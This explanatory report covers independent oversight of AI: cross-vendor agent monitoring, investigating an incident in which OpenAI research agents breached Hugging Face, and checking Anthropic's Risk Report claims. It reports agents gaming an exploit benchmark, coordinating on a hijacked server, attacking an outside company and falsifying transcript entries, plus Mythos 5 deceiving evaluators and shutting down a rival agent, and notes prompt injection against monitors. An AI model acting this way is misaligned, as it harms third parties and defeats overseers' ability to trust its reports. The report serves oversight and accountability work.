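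An outside organisation could compare fragments from several developers, and might not need whole conversations. Developers could share internet addresses, payment details or distinctive pieces of text from accounts they had already banned. Even that would raise privacy questions, since a mistaken ban at one company could spread to the rest. The comparison would also miss an attacker who runs a downloaded open-weight model on a private computer, because no company logs that part of the work.

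### Platforms that monitor other vendors' agents

Outside firms are no longer the only ones that can monitor several vendors' agents. Microsoft (2026) put Agent 365 on general sale on 1 May at $15 per user per month, and says it can manage agents from Microsoft's own tools and from partners such as Zendesk and n8n. At launch, a preview also listed agents on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and Microsoft promised that customers would soon be able to start, stop and delete them. For agents that people run on their own computers, Microsoft began with ways to find and block the OpenClaw assistant, and planned to add coding agents such as Claude Code.

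Some of the device controls, including the ability to stop a coding agent while it runs, were not yet ready and were due to enter preview in June. Microsoft's announcement doesn't include detection or false alarm rates, so a buyer can't do the calculation above for this product.

In February, OpenAI (2026) announced Frontier, a platform for businesses to build and manage agents. It said Frontier would work with other vendors' agents and give each agent its own identity and permissions. OpenAI initially offered it to a limited set of customers. Early coverage disagreed about how open it was. *Management for Agents* described an interface for managing agents regardless of the model they used, but noted that OpenAI had revealed little about the system. VentureBeat said OpenAI had not made clear whether it would open Frontier to other vendors' models and tools.

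Breadth of coverage and independence are separate properties. Agent 365 may cover many vendors' agents, but Microsoft also sells its own agents and has a commercial reason to present them well. A small firm that examines only one product may be completely independent of the product's maker but know nothing about what happens on other platforms. A monitoring company that sells no agents may still have a stake in a platform, as Microsoft's partners do when they sell advice and managed services for Agent 365.

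Microsoft's commercial interests affect what monitoring costs, although nothing above shows that it treats rivals' agents unfairly. Its standard service includes audit logs for its own AI applications, but it charges by the record for logs of other companies' applications. Those records may cost more to collect, but the pricing still gives customers on tight budgets a reason to monitor rivals' agents less closely or buy fewer of them.

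A business that runs nearly all its agents on one platform probably doesn't need an outside monitor for everyday work, because the platform has better data and can block actions directly. An outside monitor becomes more useful when the business uses several platforms, or when an insurer or regulator wants a record that the agent's vendor doesn't control. Either way, the buyer should ask whether the monitor applies the same rules to every vendor's agents and whether the business can export the raw records. Testing the monitors under the same conditions could then show which works better.

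### What a monitor costs and puts at risk

An outside monitor depends on the platforms for most of its data. A platform decides which fields to include, how long to keep records and what to charge for them, and it may sell a competing monitor. Microsoft keeps its pay-as-you-go records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, so a customer who discovers a slow attack seven months after it began may find that the first records are gone. Businesses can protect themselves by copying important logs as they arrive. Before signing with a platform, they can also ask for notice of any change in the data.

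Monitoring also intrudes on people's privacy, because the text that best explains an agent's behaviour may include private emails, medical details or a customer's complaint. The Frontier Model Forum treats how to monitor agents without a loss of privacy as an open research problem, and expects it to get harder as agents run longer tasks with many sub-agents. Wang recommends that companies decide in advance which systems may record full content, who may read it and how long to keep it.

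Some products can remove the text and keep only details such as the model and the time taken. Analysts may then be unable to tell an attack from a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to store the text for a few days, let analysts open it only after an alert, and then delete it. Some slow attacks will outlast that period, so the company might keep the text longer when an agent can move money or change access rights.

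The monitor can itself become a target. It may need to read logs from every platform and stop agents on all of them to work well. An attacker who steals its credentials could read records of much of the company's business, and one who controls it could hide an attack or shut down every agent at once. Attackers have already exploited older monitoring software. In 2020, they hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network monitoring product made by SolarWinds, and thousands of customers installed the updates. They then used that access to break into a smaller number of those customers, including US government agencies.

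AI monitors add another weakness because they read text that attackers can write. An attacker who uses an email to trick an agent into changing bank details could also include instructions for the monitor to ignore the change. If the monitor can send messages or alter permissions, the attacker might get it to do those things as well.

A company can limit the damage from a compromised monitor by splitting the monitor's powers. The part that reads untrusted text should only be able to raise alerts, while a separate program with a short list of permitted actions pauses agents. Each connection to a platform should have its own credentials with access only to the records it needs, so that stolen credentials don't work everywhere. The company should also keep a copy of its logs that the monitor can't alter or delete, and someone other than the monitoring company should review the monitor's activity.

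## Investigating an incident from outside the company

Logs and alerts can show that an agent has done something serious, but someone still has to work out what happened and why. The company that ran the agent normally starts the investigation, because it holds the records and has to stop the damage. An outside investigator follows the same steps with less control over them: preserve the records, agree on the scope and dates, obtain data and interviews, rebuild the timeline, check whether the records are complete and genuine, look for causes, and publish a report.

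METR and Redwood Research took most of these steps after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. During their six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The team used OpenAI's models, run on free credits, for most of the reading.

### How the attack unfolded

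On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a known weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of runs, each in its own sandbox, but the agents all installed software from the same internal server, Artifactory. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

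Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not lead to the flag. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a message on the shared server asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. They were reluctant to submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night. Instead, they spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected.

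That search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private files, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands on the servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

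Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation.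 The companies identified the attacker by comparing evidence.

### Why an agent incident needs a different explanation

In an ordinary breach, investigators find out how the intruder got in, what they took and whether they still have access. The company can fix the vulnerability without knowing why the intruder wanted the data. After an incident caused by an AI agent, the company may be about to run thousands more copies of the same agent, so investigators also need to find out why it acted as it did.

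OpenAI had already tried to fix the security hole. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June and used it as a message board. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the routes they had used, switched to a clean server and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave each other messages.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows methods from fields such as aviation and healthcare, where an accident usually has a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and lists the records an investigator needs to test each explanation. The table applies this framework to the Hugging Face attack.

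| Type of cause | What it covers | In the Hugging Face attack | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions and the software around the model | OpenAI trained the main model to be persistent, and training sometimes rewarded it for getting round obstacles in unintended ways | Training data, records of changes, and access to the model itself |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent received | Impossible tasks, a shared server and messages from other agents | Prompts, tool records and the messages |
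| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Agents believed in a check that did not exist, and joined an attack that they recognised as out of bounds | Transcripts that include the model's written reasoning |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision. One agent in the attack noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This shows an investigator how the agent justified joining in, but the investigator would have to study the model's training to learn why it treated that as a good enough reason.

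OpenAI did some of that work itself. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded it for doing so. In a review of one training run, OpenAI found that the model probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on, and that its unauthorised communication with other agents became more serious. OpenAI thinks the model learned to value collaboration from exercises with an official messaging tool and carried this over to tasks without one.

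OpenAI also has evidence suggesting that context affected the agents' behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the models' tendency to break into off-limits infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and harness it uses in its products. These findings are consistent with each other, but they all come from the company whose training is in question.

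### Preserving the records and choosing the dates

An agent that can attack another company may also be able to alter the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents had gained administrator control of the machines that ran Artifactory and could probably have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to delete or edit messages during the attack, but found no attempt that succeeded. The investigators think later tampering is unlikely but cannot rule it out, because they had no transcripts from the days when agents had the most control.

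Containing an incident can destroy evidence too, since staff often wipe and rebuild the affected machines. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage on 5 July before moving to a clean one. But the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the move, and none of the messages agents had left between 26 June and 6 July. It is safer to first copy everything to storage the agents can't reach, and to give the investigators that copy.

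The company also has to keep records long enough for an investigation. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a set period and extending it when an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. According to OpenAI, an agent first tried to break through Artifactory on 8 May, 73 days before the company realised its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a 30-day limit had applied to these internal runs, the earliest evidence would have been deleted by then.

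OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigation would cover. It picked 26 June as the start because agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July as the end because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. That period makes sense for a study of the attack itself, but it excludes the weeks in which agents first learned to use the server as a message board.

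The agreed questions also excluded OpenAI's own decisions, some of which look poor in hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. After the outage a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered. These details are public because OpenAI disclosed them. An outside investigator with a wider scope could have interviewed the people involved and asked why the warning went no further.

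### Testing whether the records are complete

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day of the visit.

The investigators used the board to check how complete the transcripts were. On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages related to the attack, they found the agent behind only three. Because this sample was very small, OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, so a report based on them alone would have left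 out most of it.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected them with a simple search for any ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main message board during the attack. With the larger set, the investigators could follow the agents' joint projects from start to finish, and they learned for the first time that some transcripts contained falsified entries.

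They repeated the test on the full set with a new sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted the message and six to an agent but not to a specific action. They could not find an author for the remaining message.

Even a perfect result would have left some doubt. If 3 per cent of all messages came from agents missing from the transcripts, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of those messages about one time in 20:

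0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

A sample with no untraced messages can therefore rule out a gap much larger than about 3 per cent, but not a smaller one. If three messages had been untraced, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the missing share would run from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. The investigators failed to trace one message, which gives an interval from almost zero to about 5.4 per cent.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is a reasonable best estimate, since they traced 99 of the 100 sampled messages to an agent, but the sample is too small to rule out a figure slightly below 95 per cent. A sample of 1,000 messages with ten untraced would have narrowed the range for the untraced share to between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. The transcripts also have gaps, often because a sandbox reset had wiped part of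 the record. Judging by the 93 sampled messages traced to an exact action, the transcripts contain between about 86 and 97 per cent of the activity on the board.

A sample from the board cannot reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators found some agents sharing files through an outside service and through Hugging Face's own datasets. Their searches suggest that this was a small part of the total, but they searched only the transcripts they had.

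### Testing whether the records are genuine

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent. They had found a way to make a transcript show a result that the recorded command had not produced. In one trial, an agent ran a command that should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

As far as the investigators could tell, the agents did this to deceive the scorer they imagined, and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. They did not alter their written reasoning, so the investigators could see what the agents were trying to do. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

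Skilled falsification would leave no trace in the transcript, so finding no subtle examples doesn't prove there were none. Wijk and colleagues argue that the agents would have had to get much better at falsification to hide all the evidence, and would probably have left some partly successful attempts along the way. This argument is sensible but assumes the data includes those attempts. A stronger test would compare the transcripts with records that the agents couldn't alter, such as network logs held on separate machines. The investigators could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems.

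OpenAI's report appears to conflict with this finding. It says none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record affected the logs its graders and monitors use. But the investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, or if OpenAI was describing its training runs. Checking OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the investigation, so neither document resolves the apparent conflict.

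The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and used these to estimate the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them in about 139,000 cases. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the method is probably less accurate between clusters. It is accurate enough to show which day a project began, but it may not show which of two agents made a discovery first.

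### Letting AI read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), so a small team could not have read them all in six days. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving or trying to warn people, and then read selected passages themselves. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings.

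Some of the analysts' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They could also judge an agent's behaviour too generously. When an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

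Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule out that it was covering for other agents. They had reason to worry because copies of Sol had worked with other agents on things the copies knew were forbidden.

A model from another developer would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential transcripts to a rival. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises would have kept the transcripts in-house, although it might have been less capable. The investigators could also have used it only for a second reading of a random sample of transcripts.

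Human checks are the other safeguard, and they need to include a random sample of the transcripts the AI has cleared as well as those it has flagged. Suppose people reread 50 of the roughly 1,200 cleared transcripts and find no falsified entries. By the same reasoning as before, up to about 6 per cent of the cleared transcripts, or around 70, could still contain some, which would nearly double the total number of transcripts with falsified entries. The search did miss the falsified entries of the agent that had started the message board.

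The results also depend on the definition that investigators give the AI. One search found that at least 20 per cent of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent.

Hugging Face also used AI for its investigation, but according to the security company Elastic, the leading commercial models refused to process the attack material because their safeguards treated it as dangerous. Hugging Face used its own AI analysts instead. The METR and Redwood team had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it a version of Sol without the cyber safeguards. A company that might have to investigate an attack should arrange access to a suitable model beforehand, since a developer is unlikely to give victims this kind of help while the attacker is still unknown.

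### Three accounts of the same attack

Each organisation that published an account had evidence the others lacked.

| Account | Main evidence | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own systems, and logs that the agents left on a code sandbox | About 17,600 of the attackers' actions, and how it detected them | The agents' reasoning, and events inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Its internal systems, staff and training records | Events from May onwards, the missed warnings and possible causes in training | The exact prompt, code samples and most of the agents' messages |
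| METR and Redwood | Transcripts with written reasoning, the message board and interviews | How the agents worked together, why they joined in, and the falsified entries | Causes in training, OpenAI's response, and whether its repairs will work |

Hugging Face had to work back from the intruder's actions. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes the company as saying it recovered these actions from the agent's logs and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Outside specialists also helped with the forensic work, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping out what it could do.

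The accounts disagree about the agents' motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's belief that the agent wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. METR and Redwood told Forlini (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) they had concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because the agents could already generate the answers.

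METR and Redwood have the better evidence on this point, since they read the agents' reasoning and could see from the message board that the answers came first. The agents' motives also varied. Some wanted to help other agents, and one of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's computers might control the test itself. Hiding the answers better could protect a developer from another attack by agents that only want answers, but it would do little to stop agents that already have them and want to deceive whoever is checking their work.

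The accounts also leave unclear how reliable earlier ExploitGym scores are. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible by the intended route, but OpenAI's models had at some point produced correct answers to 78 per cent of all the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or models got some of those answers in unintended ways, in which case earlier scores may have overstated what the models could do.

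Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, although Wijk and colleagues describe the prompt's main instruction, which was to use only the intended weakness. OpenAI also withheld details of the research model's training and some figures on the scale of the tests. It does not name one of the outside services that the agents used, calling it "Organization 1".

### How independent the investigation was

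OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and the AI model that analysed it, and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI also requested one of the seven questions, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, and the answer was yes. But because training was out of scope, the report covers the faulty test in more detail than how OpenAI made a model that would respond to it this way.

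OpenAI also influenced the writing. It commented on several drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. They wrote some of the first draft at OpenAI's offices, and the company sent it to them the next morning.

METR accepted such terms partly because its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues admit that worrying about putting off other developers affected their judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. They also accepted some limits to save time. In early August, they sent OpenAI a list of data that would give them more confidence, but offered to publish without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted, but provided much of the data two weeks later.

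The result is more independent than the terms suggest. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's explanation of the motive and revealed that its agents had falsified records. They also identified which statements they had checked and which they had taken from OpenAI. The greater weakness is that they could study only the evidence OpenAI gave them.

OpenAI also had outside help from the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI (2026) said was checking its understanding of what the models had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. This arrangement is common after a breach and can give a company candid advice, but the public sees only what the company chooses to share.

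### Finding the root cause

In July, shortly after OpenAI admitted its role, METR set out what a fuller investigation would involve. It wants companies to record every incident in which an agent clearly acts against its developer's or user's intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

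The proposal has two parts. The first is to establish what the agents did, what their reasoning was at the time, whether they deceived anyone and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second is to trace the behaviour to its source in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. The METR and Redwood investigation covered most of the first part and none of the second.

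For the second part, investigators would need to run the models involved in similar situations. They would also search the training data to see how often the same behaviour had appeared and whether training had rewarded it. The most demanding test is an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. An ablation could show that a particular set of training exercises caused the problem, while a search of the training data can only suggest it. But retraining a large model is expensive, and the behaviour may have several causes, so removing one set of exercises might change very little. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts earlier.

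OpenAI searched some of the training records behind the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but the outside investigators could not run the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant nobody could test an explanation by rerunning the model. A company could instead keep one copy on a sealed system for investigators. Reruns can be useful. When Anthropic reran its own incidents, the research model that had stopped its attack the first time carried on in most of the repeats.

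METR has eight weeks instead of six days to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Gathering material for METR led Anthropic's staff to the fourth incident before the two sides had agreed on terms in September.

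## Checking an AI developer's claim that its models are safe enough

A claim that a model is safe enough is harder to check than an incident is to investigate, because the claim is mostly about things that have not happened. Anthropic makes such claims in its Risk Reports, which it adopted in the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the plan as a report every three to six months, containing the company's evidence, its account of how things could go wrong and its analysis of the risk. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July.

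thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept quiet. An outside checker still has to work out which of the claims anyone could test.

### Turning a broad claim into something testable

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic claimed that two of its models "do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions" that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR quotes the sentence in its review. A checker can't test this claim without first establishing what counts as significant, which actions are autonomous, how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and which models the claim covers.

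The checker then needs a threshold, a result that would show the claim to be false. Anthropic has set a numerical threshold for automated research, where the worry is that AI could speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready for them. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

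In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Because this claim sets a numerical limit, a checker can list in advance what evidence would support or contradict it.

It also helps to separate claims about what a model can do from claims about safeguards, company process and overall risk. The table gives a simplified example of each.

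| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI has not doubled the pace of the company's research | Test scores rising at well under twice the earlier rate | Scores rising at more than twice the rate, with no likely cause except AI |
| Safeguards | Classifiers block requests for help with biological weapons | Attack tests, and proof that the classifiers run on every service | A service where the classifiers are off |
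| Company process | The company records how people use its models | A match between the logs and the raw transcripts | Conversations missing from the logs |
| Overall risk | Catastrophic risk from the models is low | Evidence for the narrower claims, and a sound argument that connects them | A serious route to harm that the argument leaves out |

In August, Anthropic disclosed a failure that shows why the distinction matters. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. An internal setting meant only for employees had switched off both the blocking and the logging, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026).

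Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the raw transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use. The models were no more capable than Anthropic had thought. But for eleven months, any claim that the classifiers covered all of Anthropic's services or that it logged all use would have been false. Its February Risk Report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are other problems it doesn't know about.

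A checker should also record the wording and date of each threshold, because companies change their thresholds. In the August report, Anthropic changed its threshold for biological weapons from models that significantly help attackers to models that can stand in for scarce human experts. The new wording may be easier to apply, but a model could cross the old threshold without crossing the new one.

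### Reviewing a document, repeating an analysis and gathering new evidence

All of these can pass for independent review, but they support different conclusions.

A reviewer can judge whether the evidence in a document supports its conclusion. In February, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported that conclusion. The risk might still have been very low even if METR was right about the argument. A reviewer can also check later versions of a document. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, then a revised version that Anthropic sent it on 3 March.

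In a document review, the reviewer can't see what the company has left out by mistake. METR could not have learned from the February Risk Report that the classifiers were off on the feedback platforms, however carefully it read the report.

In August, Anthropic tried to address this by giving Mythos 5 access to internal documents and having it review the Risk Report's honesty. According to the review, the report was mostly candid, but one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, and the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. The review was useful because the model could compare the report with material the public can't see. It was not independent, since Anthropic trained the model and controlled what it could read.

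Repeating an analysis means redoing the calculation with the company's data. This can expose arithmetic errors and show whether the answer depends on a convenient choice of method. For its November study of Anthropic's research, METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave about the same answer. But if the company's data is wrong, even a careful repetition will reproduce the error.

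New evidence can reveal things the company didn't know or hadn't written down. Outsiders can interview staff, test a model themselves, or attack the company's internal monitoring to see whether it works. A randomised experiment is the best way to measure how AI affects people's work. METR (2026) describes one that began in August 2025 with 57 software developers, paid $50 an hour. They described each task before starting it, and whether they could use AI on it was decided at random. A consistent difference in time between tasks with and without AI would then probably be due to AI.

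METR found it harder to measure how much AI speeds up software developers as more of them adopted it. Developers who rely on AI may keep out of a study the tasks they would hate to do without it, which are often the tasks where it helps most. An experiment inside Anthropic would be a much better guide than any survey to how much AI speeds up the company's research. But it would require some of its researchers to work without AI for weeks, which no AI company is likely to welcome.

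### METR's reviews of the August Risk Report

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes some of the behaviour behind the change. In controlled tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies, Mythos 5 misled evaluators about its work and tried to get around the test environment's limits. When several agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival agent.

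METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. It questioned Anthropic's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR worked from the report alone, so it had to accept Anthropic's descriptions of the tests and could not check them against the original records.

The reviewer had more information when it reviewed the section on automated research, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the Risk Report and other non-public data. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk there as low, though rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company did so with less conviction than before. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become saturated, meaning the models scored too highly for the tests to measure further improvement. The company therefore had less direct evidence of what the models could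 not do.

In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold of two years' progress in one year. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning. A company that doubles its pace will reach dangerous capabilities sooner but may not have them yet.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also thought the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Anthropic had told the public that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR got 1.97 when it ran the company's private numbers. Anthropic's phrase was accurate, but it would also fit 1.2, so a reviewer who had only the public report could not have known how close the company was to its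 own limit.

The finding of low risk also went out of date quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. By the time METR published its review, the company had two newer models that the review did not cover.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's research data

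METR's separate study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, historical data on the computing power and efficiency of training, staff numbers, spending on agents, internal surveys and measures of how much code people wrote. METR also held about 15 interviews and often met two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring research acceleration. thezvi, who reproduces METR's list, notes that Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive.

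The main published evidence is a single index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR estimated that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that readers can't see. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval, and it should be, because the interval can't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation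 of METR's summary, records considerable disagreement within the team.

METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of it. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain it. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but according to Rodriguez they don't explain why it lasted.

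Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. Those who used the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures came from interviews and informal polls on Slack. People often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's first randomised study, in 2025, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

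Even if the staff were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals could produce a much smaller one for the company. If AI made half the work of developing a model 12 times as fast but left the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged, the whole job would take about 54 per cent of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12). Development would then be only about 1.8 times as fast.

The amount of code written is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, showed that the implications for research depend on how far researchers can substitute code for other work. If every project needed a fixed amount of code and coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the number of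 projects and the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore means that the new code is longer or less useful than the old, or that researchers now write code in place of other work.

Anthropic's other published measure suggests that people still direct most of the work. By August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. Staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

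### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

A threshold of 2 lies inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so METR's benchmark estimate is too imprecise to establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that the true figure is 2 or more is about 40 per cent.

The answer also depends on what has to double. The estimate of 1.9 measures the whole pace of progress, including any part of the increase that has nothing to do with AI. As an illustration, if AI caused 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone accounts for a pace of about 1.7 times the earlier one:

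1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

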